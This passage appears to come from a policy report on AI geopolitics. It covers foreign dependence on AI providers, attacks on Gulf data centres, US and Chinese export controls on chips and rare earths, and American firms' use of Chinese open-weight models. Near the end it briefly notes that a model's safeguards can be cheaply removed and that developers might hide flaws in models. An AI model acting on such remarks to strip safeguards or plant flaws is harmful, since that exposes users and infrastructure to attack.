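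Neither approach was designed for AI models, but Britain is trying to extend its Bill to cover them. The government tabled an amendment on AI on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. An opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), explains that if an energy company or data centre used a model, the model and its developer could both count as critical suppliers, wherever the developer was. Officials could then inspect the developer and require tests, with sanctions if it refused.

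Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine such a broad power, and that Britain needs quick access to foreign models because it has no general-purpose developer of its own. The second objection shows that Britain is in a weak position, because it can punish a foreign developer that does business in the country but would struggle to make the developer stay. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was more worried about powers that Britain lacks. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists a legal right of access to models and a power to stop them among the gaps in British law.

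A company that becomes national infrastructure can also lose the freedom to choose its suppliers. Under other amendments to the Bill, ministers could order data centres, hospitals and energy companies to stop buying from a particular vendor or remove its equipment. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that ministers would not have to name the vendor publicly. The government could then force an AI company out of British infrastructure much as the Pentagon forced Anthropic out of military systems, but with less chance of a public argument.

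### If a government lost its main model provider overnight

The government of a country of ten million people might use one American company's model to sort benefit claims, translate documents, summarise medical notes and maintain software. It could suddenly lose access if the company went bankrupt, or if Washington ordered the company to stop serving foreigners, as it ordered Anthropic to do in June. CFR adds that companies could themselves cut off weaker states in a dispute over tax or content rules.

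On the first day without the model, the government still has its records, because they are on other systems. Doctors write their own notes, and translators slowly return to work. The worst problems are in offices where the model normally works with little human help. If the benefits office receives 10,000 claims a day, and the model normally handles 8,000 while staff handle the rest, it has 8,000 unanswered claims by evening.

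After 30 days with no replacement system, the office has a backlog of 240,000 claims. If a new system then lets it process 12,000 claims a day, 2,000 more than arrive, clearing the backlog takes another 120 days, so payments are late for about five months in total.

Most of that first month goes on work that has little to do with AI. Officials have to sign a contract, check the new supplier's security and test whether its model treats claims fairly. Instructions that worked with one model may work badly with another. An ordinary office might finish in weeks, but one that does secret work could take much longer, given that the Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic.

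After a year, ordinary services should be running again, perhaps at a higher price. The lasting harm depends on how many experienced staff the government had dismissed because the model did their jobs. A ministry that kept its staff has had a few months of disruption, but one that dismissed them has also lost the people who could check the new model's work.

| | No preparation | Second supplier already under contract | Open-weight model already on government machines |
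|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Automated services stop | Tested services switch within hours, if the supplier has spare computing | The most urgent services continue |
| First month | Backlogs grow while officials look for a supplier | Other services move after testing | The government looks for more chips; the hardest tasks wait |
| First year | Most services return, probably on worse terms | The government again relies on one supplier until it finds another | The model falls behind unless somebody releases a better one |

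A second supplier is the better choice if one company fails, but an open-weight model is better if the US government stops all American developers at once. Being a few months behind the frontier hardly matters for translating letters, but it may matter a lot for finding software flaws before attackers do.

The open-weight model also needs chips ready to use. If the benefits office had enough chips to do half the model's usual work, its backlog after 30 days would be 120,000 claims, and clearing them would take another 60 days instead of 120. Keeping chips idle for an emergency is expensive. A sensible government would give the standby model some routine work every day, which would also show whether it still worked.

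Losing a cloud provider would be much worse than losing only a model, because the records and the software that uses them could disappear too.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Satellite internet in Ukraine is the clearest modern case of a foreign company providing infrastructure to a state at war. Russia's invasion in February 2022 began with a cyberattack on a satellite network that Ukraine's forces used. Within days, the American company SpaceX switched on its Starlink service in Ukraine and sent the first terminals. Soldiers came to use Starlink to command units and guide drones, and hospitals and local governments used it when other networks failed. No other satellite company could offer comparable capacity.

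Starlink therefore met the first two conditions for infrastructure within months, but it was unclear who had a duty to keep it running. In the autumn of 2022 SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could not pay for the service indefinitely. Elon Musk, who controls the company, then said it would keep paying. Ukraine asked for coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea for a naval drone attack, and Musk refused because he feared escalation. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered coverage shut off in parts of Ukraine during a 2022 counter-offensive. SpaceX disputed the report.

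The Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink services in Ukraine in 2023, and Poland has paid for many of the terminals. The Pentagon's contract made Ukraine's access more secure because it gave SpaceX an obligation to a customer it wanted to keep. But that customer was the US government, so Ukraine still depended on American goodwill.

Ukraine's reliance on Starlink supports the prediction that companies will provide services states cannot easily do without. It also shows that such a company may not share the state's aims. Ukraine wanted to attack ships at Crimea, but SpaceX's owner did not want to help, and Ukraine had to accept his decision because it could not replace Starlink. An army that relied on one foreign AI model to choose targets could be in the same position.

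### Attacks on data centres in the Iran war

The 2026 Iran war showed that data centres can be military targets. After a major American and Israeli attack on Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in early March, and another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* describes structural damage, power cuts and flooding from fire-suppression systems. About 60 Amazon services failed or ran badly.

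Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", separate data centres with their own power and cooling. If a fire closes one, customers can continue in another. This design relies on accidents happening one at a time, but an enemy can choose to hit several sites at once. The drones hit two of the three zones in the UAE at the same time. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated standard recovery plans, and that customers were responsible for their own remote backups.

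Three large Emirati banks reported outages, along with payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*. Many of Amazon's customers recovered well before Amazon did. The business news site EnterpriseAM restored its website by moving to another Amazon region and recovering missing data by hand from its local systems. A bank may find such a move harder if the law requires it to keep data in the country, so rules that protect data from foreign governments can also make it more vulnerable to foreign drone attacks.

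Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again on 23 March (The National, 2026), and the last reported strike came in early April. At the end of April, Amazon said full restoration would take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*). It also suspended billing for the damaged services (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*). Suppliers usually do this when a service fails, but it does little to help a country whose banks have stopped working.

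Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack on the Bahrain site was meant to identify the role of such centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American military uses Amazon's cloud, including to run Claude. But the Cobb County Courier's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers* cites legal researchers who pointed out that storing American military data in the Gulf would require special authorisation, and knew of no such authorisation. Nobody has shown publicly that the damaged buildings were doing military work.

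Under the law of armed conflict, a data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage, according to the legal site Just Security. The expected harm to civilians must also not be excessive. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) describes Iran's attacks as likely war crimes, but says there was too little information to judge American and Israeli strikes on Tehran. The United States and Israel reportedly bombed at least two data centres on 5 March, according to Lawfare.

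Closer ties between cloud companies and armed forces will make the legal question harder. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that only commercial cloud companies can currently manage the volume of data that modern armies use. A company that accepts this work gains the protection of a powerful state, but it also gives that state's enemies a reason to attack data centres that serve hospitals and shops.

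Data centres are hard to defend physically, because an attacker can stop one by destroying the cooling equipment outside, without touching the chips. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, quotes Chris McGuire, a former American official, as suggesting that sites in the Middle East may need missile defence. Amazon can buy fences and generators, but a state has to provide air defence. If the UAE wants the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi to be dependable infrastructure, it will have to help protect the site. Spreading the same computing over many smaller sites would also reduce the risk, though it would make training a very large model harder.

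### Who got Mythos first

Infrastructure matters because many people depend on it, but a new AI model can matter to a state because very few people have it. Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that in April 2026 Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their own products.

The named partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, several security companies, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. About 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model, but all the named partners were American.

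The choice made sense because customers everywhere benefit when Apple or Microsoft repairs a flaw, so a short list of companies could protect a large part of the world. But a bank in Brazil or a railway in Poland also has its own software. Anthropic, a private company in San Francisco, was deciding who could strengthen their defences first, and it had no obligation to help such organisations.

Mythos' advantage in cyber capabilities may have been modest. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos made a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. The advantage was also brief, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported within weeks that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos.

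The US government quickly came to value access to new AI models. Two months after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk, the White House was preparing guidance to let agencies use the company's new models. Some officials wanted the government to get every new model first, but without the power to block its release. After the June order to cut off foreigners, allies could no longer think of American AI as a product anyone could buy.

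### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of their unreleased models had led each company, independently of the other, to weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. The trouble lies in the mathematics on which these methods rest, so an ordinary software update cannot fix the weaknesses. They do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and were designed to resist quantum computers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

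Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government about the weaknesses first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency, citing the discoveries, advised moving immediately to the newer standards. The companies supported the advice and brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the government and the companies coordinating to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

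This is stronger evidence of state–firm alignment than most contracts. The companies gave the government something of great intelligence value, and the government gave them advice and public support. One of the companies was Anthropic, which the Pentagon was still excluding from its systems.

Secrecy was a reasonable choice, since publishing the methods would have helped criminals before anyone could change their systems. Every country also has access to the most useful defensive advice, which is to adopt the newer standards. But other governments use the same cryptography, and they learned about the weaknesses when Washington or the companies chose to tell them. Britain's cyber security agency confirmed the findings after the United States briefed it, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Governments that received no such briefing had to trust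 the announcement.

An intelligence agency that learned of weaknesses in codes before other countries did could in principle try to read messages those countries still thought were safe. There is no public evidence that any agency has done so, but the possibility gives other governments a reason to want their own advanced models, or at least an ally that has them, because a state with neither may be the last to learn that its codes are weak.

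### Local votes against data centres

National governments can protect AI companies from foreign rivals more easily than from local opposition. On 3 November 2026 American voters decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centres in ten states. According to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), they nearly always sided against the data centres. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

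These voters may have been objecting to a data centre in their town rather than to AI. A town gets the noise and the strain on its power supply, while most of the people who use the data centre live elsewhere. The votes also took place where opponents had organised, so they are a poor guide to national opinion. Companies can build in other towns, though each refusal delays them and makes the next town more likely to object.

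The Trump administration supports rapid construction of data centres, but American states and towns control most decisions about land. Unlike many railways and power companies, data-centre companies generally have no legal right to take land with compensation. The Department of Energy has offered sites on its own land, where local votes have less force, but a data centre there still needs electricity from a grid it shares with its neighbours.

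Other countries have had similar disputes. Lee reports that Thailand froze approvals for new data centres in 2026 while it developed national standards, and that Spain and Australia were working on laws. Local resistance is a particular problem for a government that wants to become a pole, because it has to add computing power every year. China's government can overrule a town more easily than an American president can.

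## Export controls and dependence in the supply chain

A government that overcomes local opposition to a data centre still needs chips, and another government may be able to block the supply. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and China has restricted America's access to metals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need.

### Watching and cutting off

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that payments, data and goods tend to pass through a few hubs in economic networks, and that a state with authority over a hub can use it against everyone who depends on it. In their view, many scholars of globalisation overlooked this structure when they expected trade to make states depend on one another about equally, which would leave none able to coerce the rest.

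A state can make the companies that run a hub hand over information about its users. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after a prison design that lets one guard watch every cell. The state can also order the companies to cut someone off from the hub, which is the chokepoint effect. For both, the state needs legal authority over the companies and domestic institutions that can give the order.

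Farrell and Newman test the idea on two networks. Banks send payment instructions through SWIFT, a messaging system based in Belgium. The United States and its allies had the authority to monitor this traffic and exclude Iranian banks from it, but only as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could make American companies hand over data without its allies' agreement, but it had no institutions for disconnecting another country. That limit may not apply to AI services, since a US government directive was enough to make Anthropic cut off every foreigner in June 2026.

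Edward Fishman argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 that to exploit a chokepoint, a country needs a near monopoly, not just a lead in the market, and must be able to hurt the target much more than itself. The dollar is used in nearly 90 per cent of foreign exchange transactions, Nvidia has more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips, and China refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets and many electronic products. Farrell and Newman argued in 2025 that America had to prepare for a world in which other countries have chokepoints too, according to *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a post in Farrell's newsletter, Programmable Mutter.

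### From design software to data centre

Nvidia's engineers use specialised software to design a processor, and most of that software comes from three companies based in the United States. TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan, using Dutch lithography machines to print the circuits and American and Japanese machines for much of the other work. South Korean companies supply most of the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC packages the memory and processor together, and other manufacturers build them into servers, which data centre operators buy.

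| Step | Leading suppliers | Governments with most control |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands, and the United States through key parts |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Refined rare earths | Chinese companies | China |
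| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Data centre | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many others | The host country, and the operator's home country |

Most chip manufacturing happens outside the United States, but American export controls cover much of it through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a product made abroad can need an American export licence if its maker used American software or machines. TSMC uses both, so it needs a licence to make advanced AI chips for Chinese customers.

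The United States still needs its allies to make export controls work, as it did with SWIFT. The Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their own restrictions on chipmaking machines in 2023, after American pressure. If they had refused, China could have bought from ASML and Tokyo Electron much of what American companies could no longer sell it. The Netherlands therefore has some influence over how well the controls work, even though it is not a pole.

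### Four years of American controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking machines. Nvidia responded with the H800, which exchanged data with other chips slowly enough to meet the new limits. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train V3, the model it later built R1 on.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export-licensing agency, closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that from November 2023 a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries needed licences too. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the much weaker H20. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines to the controls.

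In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended export licensing to the whole world. A small group of close allies would have had nearly free access to American chips, while most other countries would have faced limits on how many they could buy. The rule also covered the weights of some closed models. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule.

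US policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times. The Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to negotiations over Chinese magnets. In December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.

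The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this decision into effect in January. Officials would judge applications for H200-class chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. An exporter had to show that American customers would not have to wait for their chips. An American laboratory had to test each shipment, and the exporter's sales of a given chip to China could not exceed half of its sales in the United States. China could therefore have bought up to a third of the two countries' combined supply of that chip. The chips also had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff.

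In July, US official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Nvidia's licensed sales to China then reached $2.4 billion in its third quarter. On 17 November the company announced that it had stopped shipping, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

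### The American rules in December 2026

The day before Nvidia's announcement, the government published its most important change since 2023. Chinese companies had been renting chips in other countries that they could not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts this. It also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. The main requirements are now as follows:

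- Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, to other countries under an American arms embargo, and to a longer list that includes Saudi Arabia and the UAE.
- They need one for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed this in May.
- They need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.
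- They need one for chips going to a data centre anywhere that will supply a large amount of computing to Chinese companies. Data centres that already do so must obtain a licence within 90 days.

The remote-access requirement does not apply to systems that recommend products or videos. The November rule's listed changes do not include ending case-by-case review for H200-class chips, so Nvidia appears to have decided on its own to stop selling.

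The threshold for remote access is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. SK Telecom used more chips than that to train its A.X K1 model. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 760 H200s would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the United States bans investment in a Chinese model. The limit therefore allows small projects but makes it hard to train a frontier model on rented chips.

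The rule also has a panopticon effect. Data centres, chip factories and exporters must investigate who their customers are and who owns those customers, and licence applications give the US government much of this information. A company in Malaysia, for example, may have to explain its Chinese business to US officials before it can expand.

Under the exemption for American owners, Microsoft can bring chips into a Malaysian data centre without a licence, while a Malaysian company needs one. This matters for sovereign AI because a rule meant to keep chips from China also makes it easier for Malaysia to rent computing from an American company than to own it.

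According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. This directly supports the prediction that security officials will decide who may buy advanced chips. Enforcement is less certain. Members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into the diversion of Nvidia chips through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

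### China's controls on metals and chips

China has copied some of America's methods. In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted memory chips, China banned exports to America of gallium, germanium and antimony that could have military uses. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began requiring licences for seven rare earths. In October it announced controls on five more and, in its own version of America's foreign direct product rule, claimed authority for the first time over foreign products that contained Chinese rare earths.

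The April measure worked within weeks. Ford had to close its Chicago plant temporarily in May because it lacked magnets, according to *Mutually assured recession*, a commentary by the investment firm Evli. American chip controls work more slowly because chips that are already installed keep running, whereas a car factory stops as soon as it runs out of magnets.

China also won concessions. After Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October 2025, China suspended its new controls for a year. The United States suspended its new rule extending its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, also for a year (Federal Register, 2025).

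China has since extended the truce by only two months at a time. The suspension of the October controls now runs to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China has suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January, but still forbids exports of dual-use goods to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Companies still need licences for the seven rare earths on the April list, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

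China limits purchases as well as sales. In 2025 officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in 2026 China required import licences for the H200. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. The November rule then made chips outside the mainland harder to use too.

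Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks the Chinese government would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). China is accepting worse chips now in the hope of a stronger industry later, which is good evidence that its government takes independence seriously.

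### Do the controls slow China or make it independent?

Supporters of the controls want to keep China short of compute. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", partly because Chinese chipmakers would take it over. Both sides could be right over different periods, if the shortage holds China back for some years but also brings Chinese chipmakers the revenue to eventually end it.

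There is good evidence that chips have been scarce in China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Huawei still produces only a small fraction of the AI compute that Nvidia does. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Nvidia chips, possibly in data centres abroad. Chinese companies would probably not take such risks to use foreign chips if domestic ones were just as good.

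The evidence on models is less favourable to the controls, since the best Chinese models are only months behind the frontier. Controls may do little to stop a well-run laboratory from training one excellent model, particularly if the laboratory can learn from American models. They probably do more to limit how many experiments Chinese companies can run and how many customers they can serve.

It is harder to tell whether the controls have sped up China's independence. China made self-sufficiency in chips a national aim in its *Made in China 2025* plan, seven years before the first AI chip controls, so it would have subsidised chipmakers anyway. But Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy from those chipmakers until the controls restricted sales of Nvidia's better products. Huawei then gained customers who would otherwise have gone to Nvidia, and those customers' engineers now find and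 fix faults in Huawei's software.

All these judgements lack the most important comparison, with a China that had faced no controls. One clue is Nvidia's statement in 2023 that sales of products newly subject to licensing to China and the other affected countries had made up 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept a similar share, it would have acquired about a fifth of the world's AI compute since 2022, rather than the tenth that Epoch estimates.

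This suggests a large effect, but the estimate is rough. American companies have increased their spending so fast that China's share might have fallen anyway. Customs records may count chips smuggled into China as another country's. China's own import limits now cause part of the shortage. TSMC could not make enough chips for everyone, so more for China would have meant fewer for other buyers.

Comparing China before and after 2022 does not isolate the effect of the controls, because ChatGPT appeared the month after the first controls and changed demand for chips everywhere. Comparing Chinese industries that face controls with those that do not is also difficult, because the government gives the most help to the industries under controls. Rapid progress there might come from subsidies that the controls provoked, subsidies that China had already planned, or both.

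The controls have probably cut China's compute substantially but had a smaller effect in delaying its models. The policy's repeated reversals may have combined the drawbacks of strict and lenient controls. Chinese companies had a reason to switch to Huawei after each ban, but in the meantime their laboratories got more American chips whenever sales resumed.

Whether export controls succeed affects the number of poles. If the controls hold, the United States may end up as the only country able to stay at the frontier after a cut-off. If they fail because China learns to make its own advanced chips, China will be more clearly able to do so than it is now. Neither outcome creates a third pole, and licensing makes one slightly less likely, since any middle power trying to become one would need American permission or goodwill to build up its compute.

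### Supply alliances and the export programme

The United States also uses the supply chain to attract allies. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, an agreement to cooperate on the supply of minerals, chips and other inputs for AI, whose signatories include Japan, South Korea, Britain and Singapore. In August 2026 the department added a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods among allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). But membership offers only limited protection. Three months later the Commerce Department put Singapore on its list of countries where chips are likely to leak to China.

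A separate programme, which Trump ordered in July 2025, promotes exports of whole American AI stacks. Companies can submit packages that combine chips, cloud services, models and applications. According to the Chinese news service Cailian Press, the Commerce Department has chosen the first 33 packages and was to accept applications for particular foreign projects from 30 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies expected to take part, and that government help is conditional. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes a new office that will be the main gateway for such exports.

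Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the US government may simply approve deals that companies would have made anyway. This risk is serious because American companies already take part in at least half of the sovereign AI projects that CNAS has counted. The programme would achieve more if it concentrated on countries that were about to choose Chinese suppliers or could not afford American ones without a loan.

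Buying a complete American package is convenient but risky for a country, because it would depend on American goodwill for its chips, cloud service and model at once. A cautious government might accept the chips, which are hard to get elsewhere, and choose its own cloud operator and model. That choice becomes more attractive as Washington uses its chokepoints more often.

### Chinese models in American companies

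American companies also depend on foreign AI. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees had spent seven months questioning Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the committees presented the three as examples of a wider trend, so the report cannot show how common the practice is.

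Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), so sales figures would not include this use. The companies chose the models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones.

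The chairs compare the models to equipment from Huawei, which small American telephone companies bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove and replace such equipment. The chairs think models could be even harder to remove, because a company can adapt one, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. DoorDash estimated that it would take six months to replace one model that was part of a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others.

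This dependence is much weaker than dependence on a supplier of chips or cloud services. In Farrell and Newman's terms, a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up its position as a hub. Alibaba cannot switch off the copy on Airbnb's servers or see what guests type, and Airbnb can make as many copies as its computers can run. A company that loses its source of open-weight models can still expand its use of the models it has and misses only later improvements, while a country that loses its chip supplier cannot easily expand beyond the chips it already owns.

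China could gain some leverage by controlling access to those improvements. The chairs report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, American companies would have to keep using ageing models, pay more or switch. An ageing model would remain good enough for summarising customer complaints for some time. China also lacks the near monopoly that Fishman thinks a chokepoint requires, since companies can buy American models or download French ones.

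Security is a better reason for concern, since ordinary tests might miss a flaw that a developer has hidden in a model. The chairs also warn about hacking. In September an American developer reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could write complete software exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. Anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing can remove such a model's safeguards. But criminals can download it whether or not Airbnb uses Qwen, so keeping Chinese models out of American companies would do little to reduce this danger.

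The report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, a requirement to list the AI components in a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Chinese experts quoted in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (Global Times, a state-run newspaper, 2026) had dismissed the inquiry in August as political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies. Those costs are real, but an American programme would reduce them by giving companies a cheap alternative. A ban without such a programme would leave companies worse off and make Washington, rather than Beijing, the government most likely to interrupt their use of Chinese AI.

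## Whether states compete by loosening AI rules

Export controls restrict what other countries can buy, but governments also decide what their own AI companies may build and sell. Fear of China tends to push them towards leniency in those decisions. Regulatory competition occurs when states set their rules in response to other states' rules, to attract or protect industry. People usually worry that it will leave every country with weak rules, though it can also make rules stricter.

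### Three possible results

Rules tend to weaken everywhere when compliance is expensive enough to be worth escaping, companies can move cheaply to a more lenient country, and much of the harm from lenient rules falls on foreigners. Each government then loosens its rules to keep its own companies or attract foreign ones.

Rules can get stricter everywhere if buyers prefer products from strictly regulated countries, because a government can then help its industry by being strict. Lobbying can have the same effect, since a company that already follows strict rules in one country wants its competitors elsewhere to bear the same cost. After the EU passed the GDPR, its data protection law, some big technology companies argued for an American equivalent (Siegmann and Anderljung, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

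Other countries may also adopt one large market's rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the EU's record of spreading its rules abroad. EU rules can spread without any foreign government acting, if companies find it cheaper to sell one product that meets them everywhere than to make two versions. Foreign governments can also copy EU laws, perhaps because they admire them, because the EU promotes them in trade talks, or because their own companies already comply.

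Siegmann and Anderljung build on Bradford's work and give five conditions that make companies more likely to follow EU rules abroad:

1. The EU market is large, and multinational companies serve it.
2. The EU's rules are stricter than other countries' in at least some respect.
3. EU regulators have the expertise to write workable rules and the means to enforce them.
4. Customers keep buying when the rules make a product dearer or less capable.
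5. Selling two versions costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

The cost of selling one version in the EU and another elsewhere varies a lot between AI products. A developer can tell European users that they are talking to a machine, and leave the notice out elsewhere, at almost no cost. But if compliance requires changes early in development, the company may have to build and maintain two systems. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected the EU's AI Act to change medical devices and some software for managing workers in other countries too. They thought this less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. Products classed as high-risk in the draft Act made up perhaps 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market.

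Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicts only a limited Brussels effect, and *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* suggests that the idea overestimates the Act's influence. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, note that Apple moved to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them but, like Meta, delayed or avoided launching its latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. They expect governments to insist on their own rules for things like computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate only where the benefit is clear. Nobody can fully test these predictions yet, because the EU has postponed most of its high-risk rules until at least December 2027.

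### A game between two states

A simple game shows when competition weakens rules. Two states, A and B, each choose strict or lax AI rules. A lax state takes business worth g from a strict neighbour, which loses the same amount. Each lax state also causes harm h to itself and the same harm to the other. If g is 3 and h is 2, the results are as follows, with A's first in each pair:

| | B is strict | B is lax |
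|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| A is lax | 1, −5 | −4, −4 |

If state B has strict rules, state A gets 1 with lax rules and 0 with strict ones. If B has lax rules, A gets −4 with lax rules and −5 with strict ones. A therefore chooses lax rules whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both get −4, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both had strict rules.

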